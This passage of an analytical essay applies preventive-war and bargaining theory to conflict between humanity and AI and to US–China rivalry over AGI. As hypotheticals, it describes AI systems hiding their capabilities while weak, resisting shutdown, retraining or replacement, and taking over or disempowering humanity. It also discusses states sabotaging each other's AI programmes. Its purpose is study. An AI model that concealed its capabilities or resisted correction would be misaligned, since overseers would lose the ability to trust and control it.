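But a jump on a test is different from a jump in p. Suddenly learning arithmetic brings a model no closer to defeating anyone, whereas a model whose hacking skills improve smoothly could become much more likely to win once it can get past the last important defence. The history of war has similar thresholds, which an index of steel output and population would not show. *Preventive War* (Levy, 2011) lists several steps that gave a rival a motive for preventive war, including Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian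 railway, which worried Japan in 1904, and Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955, which worried Israel.

Gradual rises can also cause war if they continue for long enough, as Krainin (2017) shows in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*. Suppose that there are 20 periods, that C is 2, and that the AI side's chance of winning rises by 0.1 a period from 0.1 to 0.9. If the rise stopped after one step, the left side of the condition would be 1.8, which is less than C, and humanity would accept a deal. But if the rise continues to 0.9, humanity can count on little more than a tenth of the pot in each of the last twelve periods, even if it takes the whole pot in each of the first eight. For humanity, peace is then worth at most 9.2 plus the AI side's cost of war, whereas war now is worth 18 less humanity's own cost. Leaving those costs aside, the difference is 8.8, which is far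 greater than C.

The results differ because of who controls the pace. In Fearon's 1996 model, power shifts only when the declining state concedes something, so it can refuse any step that would leave it worse off than fighting. In the 20-period example, the AI side grows stronger whether or not the two sides make a deal. AI progress could resemble either case. An AI that needs permission for every new data centre is close to Fearon's model, while one that improves because companies are competing to build better AI is close to the 20-period example.

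Speed also matters in ways these models leave out. Levy notes in the 2011 article that a rapid rise leaves the declining state less time to arm, find allies or come to terms with its rival. Leaders who do not know how far the rival will go may also treat the speed of its rise as a clue.

### Hidden rises and the reasons to wait

The argument so far assumes that both sides know exactly how much stronger one of them will be. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) consider a state whose rival may not be able to see whether it decides to arm. If the rival can see the decision, the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from arming, and there is peace. Otherwise, the state may be tempted to arm in secret, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone. The more effective such attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that was not arming. They apply this to the American invasion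 of Iraq in 2003, after which investigators did not find the weapons programmes that American leaders had cited.

A company that reliably knew what its AI systems could do and were planning could likewise deter a dangerous rise by threatening to shut them down. Without that knowledge, it might miss a dangerous system or shut down a harmless one. A harmless system that expected to be shut down might have reason to resist, even if it had never intended to gain power.

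The rising side has a strong incentive to avoid an early war. In the first row of the table, the AI side could expect 0.5 from fighting now, before subtracting losses from the war, but 3.6 from the next period on if it waits. A rational AI would therefore give way in disputes, accept restrictions and perhaps conceal how capable it was. This makes a weak AI's good behaviour poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong.

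States do not always follow this advice. Levy asks why Russian leaders confronted Germany in 1914 rather than buying time until their army was ready. They may have misjudged the balance of power, or domestic politics may have pushed them into the confrontation. He adds that most historical research on preventive war focuses on the declining state, so there is little evidence about how rising states respond to the danger.

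Fearon suggests that the rising side could also avert an attack by giving away some of its new strength. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make comparable gains, which reduced their incentive to attack it. An AI could do something similar by helping people build better defences against it, though this would reassure them only if the AI could not later undo the work.

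### Germany and Russia in 1914

Scholars discuss the First World War more than any other case. According to Levy, German military leaders were confident that for years to come they could win a war against Russia alone. But Russia was reforming its army and modernizing its railways, and they feared that by 1917 they might no longer be able to beat Russia and France together. In 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, called war unavoidable and said "the sooner the better".

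Fearon explains why a deal would have been hard to make. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which German and Austrian leaders thought might break up Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but the promise would have been worthless because Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat more aggressive policy once Russia was stronger.

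Even so, Fearon doubts that this logic caused the war by itself. At the start of the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. He thinks fear of Russia's rise made them much more willing to risk war, and uncertainty about what Russia and Britain would do helped bring it about.

Van Evera's *Cult of the Offensive* instead emphasizes the mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage. Recent wars had shown that new weapons favoured the defender, but European leaders overlooked this and adopted plans that relied on attack. Powell's model connects this belief to shifting power, because a side that waits gives its enemy the chance to strike first. If attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by f, being attacked lowers it by f, and d is 0.2, then no division is stable once f is above 0.125. At parity, an f of 0.125 gives whoever attacks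 first a 62.5 percent chance of winning.

Fearon thinks a first-strike advantage usually makes other causes of war worse rather than causing war by itself. European leaders had lived at peace with the same military technology before the crisis of July 1914, and they began to worry about striking first only late in that crisis. The advantage could be larger between humans and AI, since it is much easier to shut down a system that does not expect it than one that has already copied itself.

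### Iraq's reactor and the Soviet arsenal

Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's reactor shows that a state may act long before a rival catches up. Levy observes that a state with no fear of being overtaken soon may still care whether a rival crosses certain thresholds, the clearest of which is acquiring nuclear weapons. The strike also required much less of Israel than a war would have. Levy says the main considerations in such cases are how likely the target is to retaliate, how much the strike will damage its programme, and how soon it can rebuild. If it can rebuild within a few years, the benefits may not be worth the risk.

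The United States faced a larger version of this choice as the Soviet Union built up its nuclear arsenal, though it never attacked the Soviet Union. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the country had to stay ready indefinitely to inflict more damage than the Soviet Union could, the cost would drive it either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, its leaders would have to consider whether they had a duty to start a war at the best available moment.

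The simple condition seems to predict an attack, because the United States had a large advantage that it expected to lose. One reason for restraint was moral and political. Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* notes that President Harry Truman called preventive wars "weapons of dictators", and that an official strategy paper of 1950 said many Americans would find the idea repugnant. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, finds that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Levy thinks this claim is too strong but agrees that democracies are probably more constrained than other states. The Carnegie Council counts the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a preventive war by a democracy.

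The condition suggests another reason, because C includes the rising side's losses in a later war. If both countries were going to have large nuclear arsenals, the Soviet Union would also have had a great deal to lose in such a war, so it could not have taken whatever it wanted by threatening one. The United States could therefore expect a tolerable peace even after losing its advantage. Humanity could not count on such a peace with an AI that expected to win a war with few losses.

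Powell uses Eisenhower's letter to argue that a state can have a reason to attack a rival even without a shift in power. Deterring the rival costs money every year, while a successful war would end the expense. If deterrence takes 10 percent of the pot in each period and a war that is sure to succeed would cost one whole pot, the savings equal the cost of the war after ten periods. Monitoring and guarding powerful AI systems forever would also be expensive, which could give humans a reason to eliminate them even if they were not getting stronger.

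### How often the motive leads to war

The historian A.J.P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Levy cannot think of any war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause. The two views are compatible if fear of decline often contributes to wars that also need another cause. Levy therefore prefers to call prevention a motive for war rather than a type of war.

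*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* estimates that 29 percent of 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 were preventive or pre-emptive, with a range of 19 to 33 percent depending on the assumptions. The share that were preventive may be lower, since the estimate also includes pre-emptive wars. The estimate can't be used to work out how often a shift in power leads to war, because it leaves out the shifts that passed peacefully.

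Two statistical studies of that question reach different answers. *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (Lemke 2003) finds that the motive is often present but has no consistent effect on the chance of war. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson 2015) argues that a proper test needs a measure of what leaders expect, since observed power shows only what has already happened. It uses a model to forecast each state's future power, and finds that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war goes up, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it now.

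Bell and Johnson's result deserves more weight because their measure is closer to the theory, although a statistical forecast may differ from what leaders believed at the time. Both kinds of study will miss some of the most important shifts if they rely on broad indexes of national strength. Levy suggests measuring military, economic and demographic power separately, because declining states have feared different things. In the 1930s, France worried most about the German army, while Britain worried about German air power.

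### Would humans see the rise, agree and act?

This reasoning is difficult to apply to AI because humans are building their own rival. Germany could not stop Russia's railways by refusing to pay for them, but people can stop training stronger AI. In the example with five periods and p1 at 0.1, the motive for war disappears if p2 will be no higher than 0.25. Goldstein therefore proposes a cap on improvements in AI capabilities. A reliable cap would be much better than a war but, like an attack, it would require people to recognize the danger, agree on what to do and act.

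A rising AI rival is hard to recognize because test scores are a poor guide to p, and many people expect AI to remain a docile tool. States have misjudged rising rivals even when they could count the rivals' soldiers. Levy's research on the 1930s suggests that British leaders appeased Germany largely because they expected its advantage to be temporary. Humans who thought AI progress was about to stall might reason the same way.

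Agreement may be even harder. Levy cites the historian Alfred Vagts, who argued that alliances cannot easily wage preventive wars, and that a single autocratic power generally starts them. Humanity is at best a loose alliance, and some of its members own the AI systems. A company that shuts down its best model bears most of the loss but shares the gain in safety with everyone. Governments may also hold back for fear of falling behind other states.

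The number of powerful players could also affect the decision. Levy expects shifts between two dominant powers to be more dangerous than shifts among many, because a declining state with only one major rival has fewer possible allies and less reason to fear that a third state will exploit its losses. A contest between humanity and one united AI side would resemble a shift between two powers. If several AI systems had different goals, humans might be able to ally with some of them against the strongest.

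Leaders also have personal reasons to delay. They would take the blame for a damaging conflict now, while their successors would face the consequences of waiting. But Levy notes that people often take large risks to avoid a loss. Leaders who came to see AI as a threat to their own position might therefore act more recklessly than the theory predicts.

Acting also becomes harder over time. Turning off a system that runs in one data centre is easy, but it achieves much less if copies exist elsewhere or another company can soon train an equivalent. Once hospitals, banks and power grids depend on AI, shutting it down would do serious harm. So acting is easiest while AI is weak, when people have the least evidence that they need to.

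This delay could move the peak of danger towards parity, even though humanity's motive to attack is stronger earlier. In the table's example, humanity should attack whenever p1 is below 0.62, and the sooner the better. If people ignored the rise until p1 reached 0.4 or 0.5, war would still be better for them than any deal they could believe in, but they would be much more likely to lose it. If they waited until 0.7, they would do better to negotiate.

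### Bargains over self-improvement and shutdown

Humans and AI would also have to negotiate over things that are themselves sources of power. Fearon's example is the war between Finland and the Soviet Union that began in 1939. The Soviet leader Joseph Stalin wanted some tiny Finnish islands that he seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the advantage to press for more. Both sides clearly wanted to avoid the costly war that followed.

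Goldstein expects similar trouble over an AI's right to improve itself. Greater abilities make almost any goal easier to achieve, so an AI would probably want this right. Humans would want to deny it because self-improvement would make the AI more powerful. He sees no obvious compromise, since even a limited improvement would shift some power to the AI.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic. Fearon's 1996 model is about this kind of bargain, and in it small shifts do not cause war. If d is 0.2, humans and AI could in principle agree on any improvement that would raise p by less than 0.25. But it would be difficult to keep a limited improvement limited. If the AI can use each improvement to make the next one faster, a small concession may lead to a large jump. Humans would also need a way to check that the AI had not gone further than agreed.

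An off-switch shifts power in the opposite direction, and Goldstein expects an AI to resist one. If the AI had an even chance of winning and accepted a switch that always works, its chance would fall from 0.5 to zero, twice the drop that leads to war when d is 0.2. If the switch worked only 40 percent of the time, the AI's chance would fall to 0.3, and a deal would still be possible. Salib and Goldstein's proposal for an unreliable off-switch could therefore allow a bargain that a perfect switch would prevent, but the AI would have to believe that humans would not keep making the switch more reliable.

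### An AI that expects replacement

AI as a whole may gain power while each individual system loses it. Companies regularly replace their models with better ones, so a misaligned system may expect to lose whatever power it has. That system is then in the position of the declining side, with humans as the rising rival.

Suppose the system has a chance a of winning if it fights now and no chance after it is replaced. As before, there are five periods and fighting costs each side 0.25. If humans leave the system with 0.05 of the pot until they replace it and nothing afterwards, it prefers to fight when 5a − 0.25 > 0.05, or when a is above 0.06. A system that cared only about the present period would fight only if a was above 0.30. An AI whose goals extend further into the future therefore becomes dangerous much sooner.

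An attack with a 6 percent chance of success looks reckless, and Levy notes that weak states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals that are pulling further ahead. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is an important exception. Levy's article introduces the political scientist Dale Copeland's argument that Japanese leaders expected economic and military decline because trade restrictions would cut off resources they badly needed. They thought war was the lesser evil. An AI that expected humans to delete or retrain it might see its choice the same way.

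Much depends on whether the system expects its successor to share its goals. If it does, it loses little by giving way, and it has the rising side's reasons to be patient. If the company is replacing it to get a model with different goals, it gains nothing by waiting. Both sides could then have a preventive motive at once. A possible precedent, from Levy, is the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Before the war, France feared Prussia's rise and Prussia was concerned about reforms to the French army.

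Humans could promise to look after the old system's interests after replacing it, but the system could not enforce that promise. Supporting its goals in advance would not require the same trust. If humans spent half of the present pot on those goals before replacing the system, its threshold for fighting would rise from 0.06 to 0.15. The support would have to take a form that the system could not use as a weapon, such as work on a project it valued rather than more computing power.

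## War between states over advanced AI

Advanced AI could lead to a catastrophic war even if no AI system ever turned against people. A government that expected a rival's next AI systems to make the rival far stronger would have the same motive for preventive war as a declining state. It might bomb or secretly sabotage the rival's data centres before those systems were ready. Such a war would be fought between humans, and it could begin while AI systems still had almost no chance of defeating humanity themselves.

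Such a government fears that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as a state's ability to get its way in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. People who think AI could bring such an advantage imagine unstoppable cyberattacks, explosive economic growth, or missile defences that would make an opponent's nuclear weapons useless. Nobody knows whether any of this is possible. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that what leaders believe and expect matters more for peace than the facts do. Leaders might attack to prevent an advantage that was never going to exist, or do nothing while a rival came close to gaining a real one.

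### When an attack looks worthwhile

Suppose a state holds half (0.50) of everything that it and its rival want, and would keep only 0.05 if the rival came to dominate it. Attacking the rival's AI programme might remove the threat, letting the state keep its 0.50, or it might set off a major war that leaves the state with nothing. If the attack fails without causing a war, the state faces the same threat as before. The table gives the highest risk of major war at which attacking is still better than waiting.

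| State's estimate of the chance that its rival will dominate it | If the attack has a 20 percent chance of working | If the attack has an 80 percent chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 4% |
| 20% | 4% | 15% |
| 80% | 34% | 67% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the risk of war a state would accept depends on its beliefs. With the same weapons, it would accept almost no risk in the first row and a very large one in the last.

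The first row also suggests that sabotage is more likely than open war. If a covert cyberattack carries less than a 1 percent risk of war, it looks worthwhile even to a state that doubts the threat and expects the attack to fail. Mueller makes the related point that defences deter an attacker by making success unlikely, which does little good if the attacker has almost nothing to lose by trying.

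### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* is about AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They introduce Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, so a state that expects sabotage has little reason to try. They consider sabotage fairly easy, by means that range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and they believe MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

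*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a similar arrangement as a possible default. States could begin with cyberattacks or by corrupting a rival's models, and in extreme cases go on to destroy data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might also lead them to restrain themselves. A state might fear both that its rival will dominate it and that its rival will lose control of a misaligned system. The second fear would remain even if the two governments fully trusted each other's intentions.

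The comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas a state under MAIM threatens to attack a research project that has not yet harmed anyone. The state therefore has to decide when the project has gone too far. It may start a conflict over ordinary research if it acts early, but it may be too late to stop the project if it waits for proof.

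Mueller raises several practical difficulties. Leaving American AI facilities open to attack could reassure rivals, but it would be hard to arrange because the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to several private companies. It also conflicts with the usual advice to protect data centres. A victim of covert sabotage may not know whom to punish. A state that is losing the race might accept damage to its own AI industry in exchange for damaging its rival's. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook for a queen and cites the commentary on MAIM by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

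MAIM therefore depends on sabotage being neither too hard nor too easy. If it is too hard, a state that wants to stop its rival has to consider open attack. If it is easy to carry out and hard to trace, states may sabotage each other constantly, and any of these operations could escalate.

Some alternatives don't involve the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI, whoever gets there first, by making its AI industry harder to cripple and preparing to counter AI-enabled weapons. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds dangers that all states share, such as misuse and misalignment,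 to a mathematical model of the race and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

### Which side would attack, and when

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that put pressure on states to attack preventively. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies this framework to three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low. But it rates an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI as more likely than an attack to prevent one, although the state that is behind might seem the more natural attacker. This may be because a state with AGI has already seen what the technology can do, whereas a state that fears a rival's future AGI has to act on a forecast.

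*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, divides the rivalry between the United States and China into four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. The state that is behind has the most reason to attack in the second phase. The leader's motive is strongest late in the third, when its rival is about to catch up. The risk of war could therefore peak twice. CNAS warns that the phases may blur if nobody can tell exactly when AGI has arrived.

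CNAS also wants the US government to rehearse a crisis in which China is close to AGI, and to work out when and how it might intervene. The report raised the possibility of military strikes on Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough put China ahead. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, records that critics widely called the idea reckless and that no such attack has happened. But data centres are already military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, though not to slow anyone's progress towards AGI.

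### The gap between the United States and China

The United States leads, but its models are probably not much better than those of other countries. In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The historian Niall Ferguson reports Anthropic's estimate that foreign developers and open-source models would match it within six to 18 months, or between late 2026 and late 2027 (Ferguson (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). Anthropic had introduced Mythos 5.2 by November, so matching the original would not close the gap.

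The gap in computing power is wider. Ferguson writes that the United States invests much more in computing, while China cannot get the Dutch machines it would need to make advanced chips cheaply and in large numbers. He quotes an Anthropic projection that the United States will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightens its restrictions on Chinese access. He later writes as if the United States already had that advantage. China, however, generates more electricity, builds data centres faster and has a near monopoly on some of the metals chipmakers need.

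How much a lead in AI threatens other states depends on what the leader can do before they catch up. Mueller expects countries to need more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it widely into their economies and armed forces. If so, a rival that was 18 months behind would have time to catch up. But if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, a lead of a few months could grow. Governments that expected different outcomes could therefore disagree about whether the same lead was harmless or intolerable.

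Taiwan, which China claims, is a specific place to fight over because its factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. Ferguson suggests that China might try to control the chip supply without invading, for example by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to resist. The concentration of factories makes a move against them more tempting, because it could affect a whole industry at once. American companies would also have more to lose than Chinese ones, because they have full access to these chips and China has only limited access.

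### What holds leaders back

Nuclear weapons reduce the danger in two ways. They make an attack on a nuclear-armed rival extremely risky, and they limit what the rival could do with better AI. On the second point, James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even AGI could not give an attacker much confidence of destroying all of a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons. The defender can use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and keep its systems off networks, and the attacker cannot rehearse the real operation. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by sea. A country that fell behind in AI could therefore still deter an invasion.

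The essay *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that leaders who share its view of AGI's limits have much less to fear from a rival's progress. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think leaders might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI was visibly undergoing an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

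Disbelief is another restraint. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no concrete experience of it. Chan (2026) told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a powerful tool. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is less central for China's AI community than for Silicon Valley's. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least in public, though they warn that American talk of a race could provoke one.

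This restraint creates a problem for anyone who advises governments. The newsletter Import AI sums up the RAND research by saying that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Explaining the technology's potential to leaders may therefore increase the danger of an attack, while keeping them ignorant leaves them unprepared for the technology's other effects. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, but notes that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate it to attract investment.

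A government that ignored AI for years might change its mind only when a rival's progress became too obvious to dismiss, and by then it might think it had only weeks to act. That would leave little time to negotiate or check whether the alarm was justified. Doubt about how large or close the danger is can strengthen the pressure to attack. But RAND notes, in an analysis republished as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, that uncertainty may also make leaders hesitate to take large risks.

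A state that is behind may also have better options than attacking. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and use them more effectively. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to do the same if China gets there first. An attack would destroy the research that the trailing state hoped to exploit. That state has less reason to hold back if its leaders believe that the first state to reach AGI cannot be caught.

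### Can the leader promise restraint?

The leader could try to remove the motive for an attack by promising not to exploit its advantage. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could make such a promise believable. They focus on "trampling", by which they mean using AI to threaten another country's survival, and set aside milder uses of power.

The promise faces a severe form of the commitment problem familiar from other rising powers, because it has to hold when the United States would be much stronger than it is now. A penalty that seems large today might look trivial to a country that AI had made enormously rich. An aggressive government could make the same promise as a peaceful one, then break it once it was dominant. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change. Even if a rival trusts the current president, it cannot know who will be in office later or how so much power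 will affect them.

Leaders normally have some reason to keep public promises because breaking them is embarrassing. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited, and other states might be too weak to punish a dominant United States. They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling difficult or impossible. Other measures they discuss include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI systems behave, and using hardware to keep systems from having certain capabilities. Some of their other ideas depend on technology that does not exist yet.

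The task becomes easier if the rival is uncertain. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be the one to gain it, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then trample the rival. The rival's overall chance of being trampled is the product of these, or 10 percent. If a promise of restraint lowers the 40 percent figure to 20 percent, the overall chance falls to 5 percent. In the earlier example, where an attack works 80 percent of the time, the highest risk of war the rival would accept then falls from about 7 percent to about 4 percent. The promise therefore helps even if the rival doesn't fully believe it, and it needs to last only until the rival catches up.

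A visible breakthrough would remove much of this uncertainty, so promises would be least effective when the temptation to attack was greatest. Companies could also undermine these promises. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of China, and says that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations. Chinese readers may not distinguish sharply between the company's views and the US government's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power.

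### Smaller wars

A war over AI could start without any state deciding to attack an AI programme. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines how civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts could draw in the great powers. It breaks the risk into four steps: a smaller conflict occurs, great powers back opposite sides, their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and attempts to calm the crisis fail. Multiplying the chances of these steps gives the risk of a great-power war.

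They don't put numbers on the steps, but an invented example shows why the last one matters. Suppose great powers back opposite sides in a fifth of smaller conflicts, one in twenty of those creates serious pressure to escalate, and leaders defuse 95 percent of these crises. Each smaller conflict then carries a 0.05 percent risk. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946, which would put the total risk at about 3 percent a year. If leaders defused only 90 percent of the crises, the total risk would double.

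AI could make crises harder to defuse. Autonomous weapons might hit the wrong target, faked videos might make it harder to tell what happened, and faster warfare would leave less time to talk. AI could also help with early warning. Kempkey and colleagues are more confident that the overall effect is harmful than that it is large.

The main evidence against them is the Cold War, when dozens of proxy wars produced no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They reply that the danger was serious and leaders managed it, sometimes only just, and they cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984. Those alarms show that nuclear accidents were possible, but they are weak evidence about proxy wars. A better reply is that the record is too short to rule out a substantial risk. If each of 40 proxy wars had carried a 7 percent chance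 of a superpower war, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of none. Finding no direct war between leading powers also depends on leaving out Korea, where a war between two smaller states led to direct fighting between American and Chinese forces, which Houweling and Siccama count as a war between leading powers.

Smaller wars could also change what leaders believe about AI. Kempkey and colleagues report that a Ukrainian system uses AI to scan drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. A government that sees AI prove decisive on a battlefield may more easily imagine a rival winning with a better system. But the war in Ukraine may so far suggest that AI favours defenders, because cheap drones have inflicted heavy losses on large armoured attacks. If leaders draw that conclusion, they will have less reason to fear a sudden attack.

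### How this changes the risk curve

The risk of war could rise sharply before AI matches humanity, while people still fully control it, as soon as leaders believe that a rival is close to a breakthrough and that an attack could stop it. This would add a peak before parity on a graph of risk against AI capability. The peak could also shift without any change in the technology, since a persuasive intelligence report might be enough to change what leaders believe.

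In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether getting through this period quickly would be safer. Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which no state knows how close its rivals are, and that a faster and more transparent race could shorten it. Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous, partly because competitors neglect safety. He also warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Shortening the period reduces total risk only if the risk per year rises by a smaller factor than the period shrinks.

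MAIM would have the opposite effect and prolong the period of risk. If threats of sabotage keep AI weak, states spend longer watching each other for signs of a breakthrough, so even a low yearly risk of war could add up.

The danger could pass in several ways. If one state gained a decisive advantage, the others might no longer be able to fight it, although they could be much worse off. If rivals kept pace with one another, none would have a lead worth attacking, but each new generation of AI could revive the fear that someone was about to pull ahead. An agreement might last longer if states could verify it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, explain that this is hard because civilian and military AI often work in the same way, so inspectors would need access to both commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that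 make military systems recognizably different. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

A war between states could also bring forward a conflict with AI. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that governments under pressure in smaller wars might deploy systems they do not fully trust and give them more control over intelligence and military decisions. They call this the most speculative part of their analysis. The same pressures would apply in a war between great powers, and a misaligned system with that control would have a better chance of winning a later fight against humanity.

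## What happens when AI is far stronger than humanity

If AI systems kept gaining power, they would eventually be almost certain to win any war against humanity. People who understood this would have little to gain by fighting, and the AI systems might not need to fight. The chance of war could then fall well below its level when the two sides were about equally strong. Whether the danger also falls depends on what peace would be like for humanity.

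### Peace by submission

Very unequal states may fight less often partly because the weaker one gives in. In June 1940 the Soviet Union demanded that Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia form new governments and admit its troops. All three agreed, and by August the Soviet Union had annexed them. These annexations would not be counted as wars, but the three countries lost their independence for half a century. They regained it as the Soviet Union collapsed, but people who submitted to a much stronger AI could not rely on it collapsing too.

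The bargaining model also allows for this kind of peace. Suppose the AI side has a 99 percent chance of winning and war would destroy only 0.8 percent of the pot. Both sides then prefer a deal to war if it leaves humanity with about 1.0 to 1.8 percent of the pot. If people held 95 percent before, the pot would have to grow more than 50-fold for them to have as much as they started with. Growth on that scale is imaginable if AI spreads into space, but people would have no way to make the AI keep its side of the deal.

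For humanity, giving way could itself be the catastrophe, if it meant that people permanently lost any real say over their future.

### Fighting and catastrophe

The total risk depends on how likely a conflict is, how likely humanity is to lose it, and how likely peace is to end in lasting disempowerment. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Chance of conflict | Chance that humanity loses it | Chance that peace means lasting disempowerment | Total chance of catastrophe |
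|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI far weaker | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0.05% |
| Parity | 20% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| AI far stronger | 5% | Nearly 100% | 20% | About 24% |

At parity, a 20 percent chance of conflict and a 50 percent chance of losing it give a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. When AI is far stronger, the chance of conflict is only 5 percent, but humanity almost surely loses, which contributes about 5 percentage points. The other 95 percent of the time there is peace, and a 20 percent chance that it means disempowerment adds 19 points. The total is about 24 percent, so the table shows a higher risk of catastrophe here than at parity, where conflict is most likely.

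The result depends heavily on the 20 percent figure. If peace with a far stronger AI led to disempowerment less than about 5 percent of the time, the total would be lower than at parity. The zero for parity is also optimistic, since an equally strong AI might gain lasting control through a series of peaceful deals. If peace at parity carried a 10 percent chance of disempowerment, the total at parity would be 18 percent, and the break-even figure for a far stronger AI would rise to about 14 percent.

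### What might still restrain a very strong AI

Salib and Goldstein think AI would need to be extraordinarily powerful before it had no reason to cooperate with people. It would have to be able to win while giving up almost nothing, using weapons that were deadly to humans but left the world's resources intact. It would also have to strike too fast for people to destroy those resources out of spite, and have nothing to gain from trade. They accept that cooperation would be impossible with an AI that powerful, but they expect many superintelligent systems to fall short of that level.

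Their main reason to expect trade to last is comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at every job can still gain by leaving some of the work to others. Their example is Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty, an accountant who takes twice as long but charges $300.

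An AI could benefit from trading with people even for work it does better than they do. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than people at maintaining its own servers. Any computing power it spends on steering repair robots is unavailable for finding primes, so it might give people something it can produce easily, such as a vaccine formula, in return for looking after the servers. Because there are infinitely many primes, it will always have a better use for its computing power than steering robots, however capable it becomes.

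Whether this protects people depends on what the AI is short of. Suppose a repair robot uses 50 watts and an advanced chip, while a human worker needs no chip but uses 100 watts, roughly what a human body runs on. An AI that is short of chips gains by hiring the person, because doing so frees a chip and uses only energy it can spare. An AI that is short of energy uses an extra 50 watts for every person it hires. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would do best to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a powerful AI would end energy shortages, for example by building fusion reactors, and would then be limited mainly by chips. But growing food also takes land and sunlight, which the AI could use for other things.

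### Taking instead of trading

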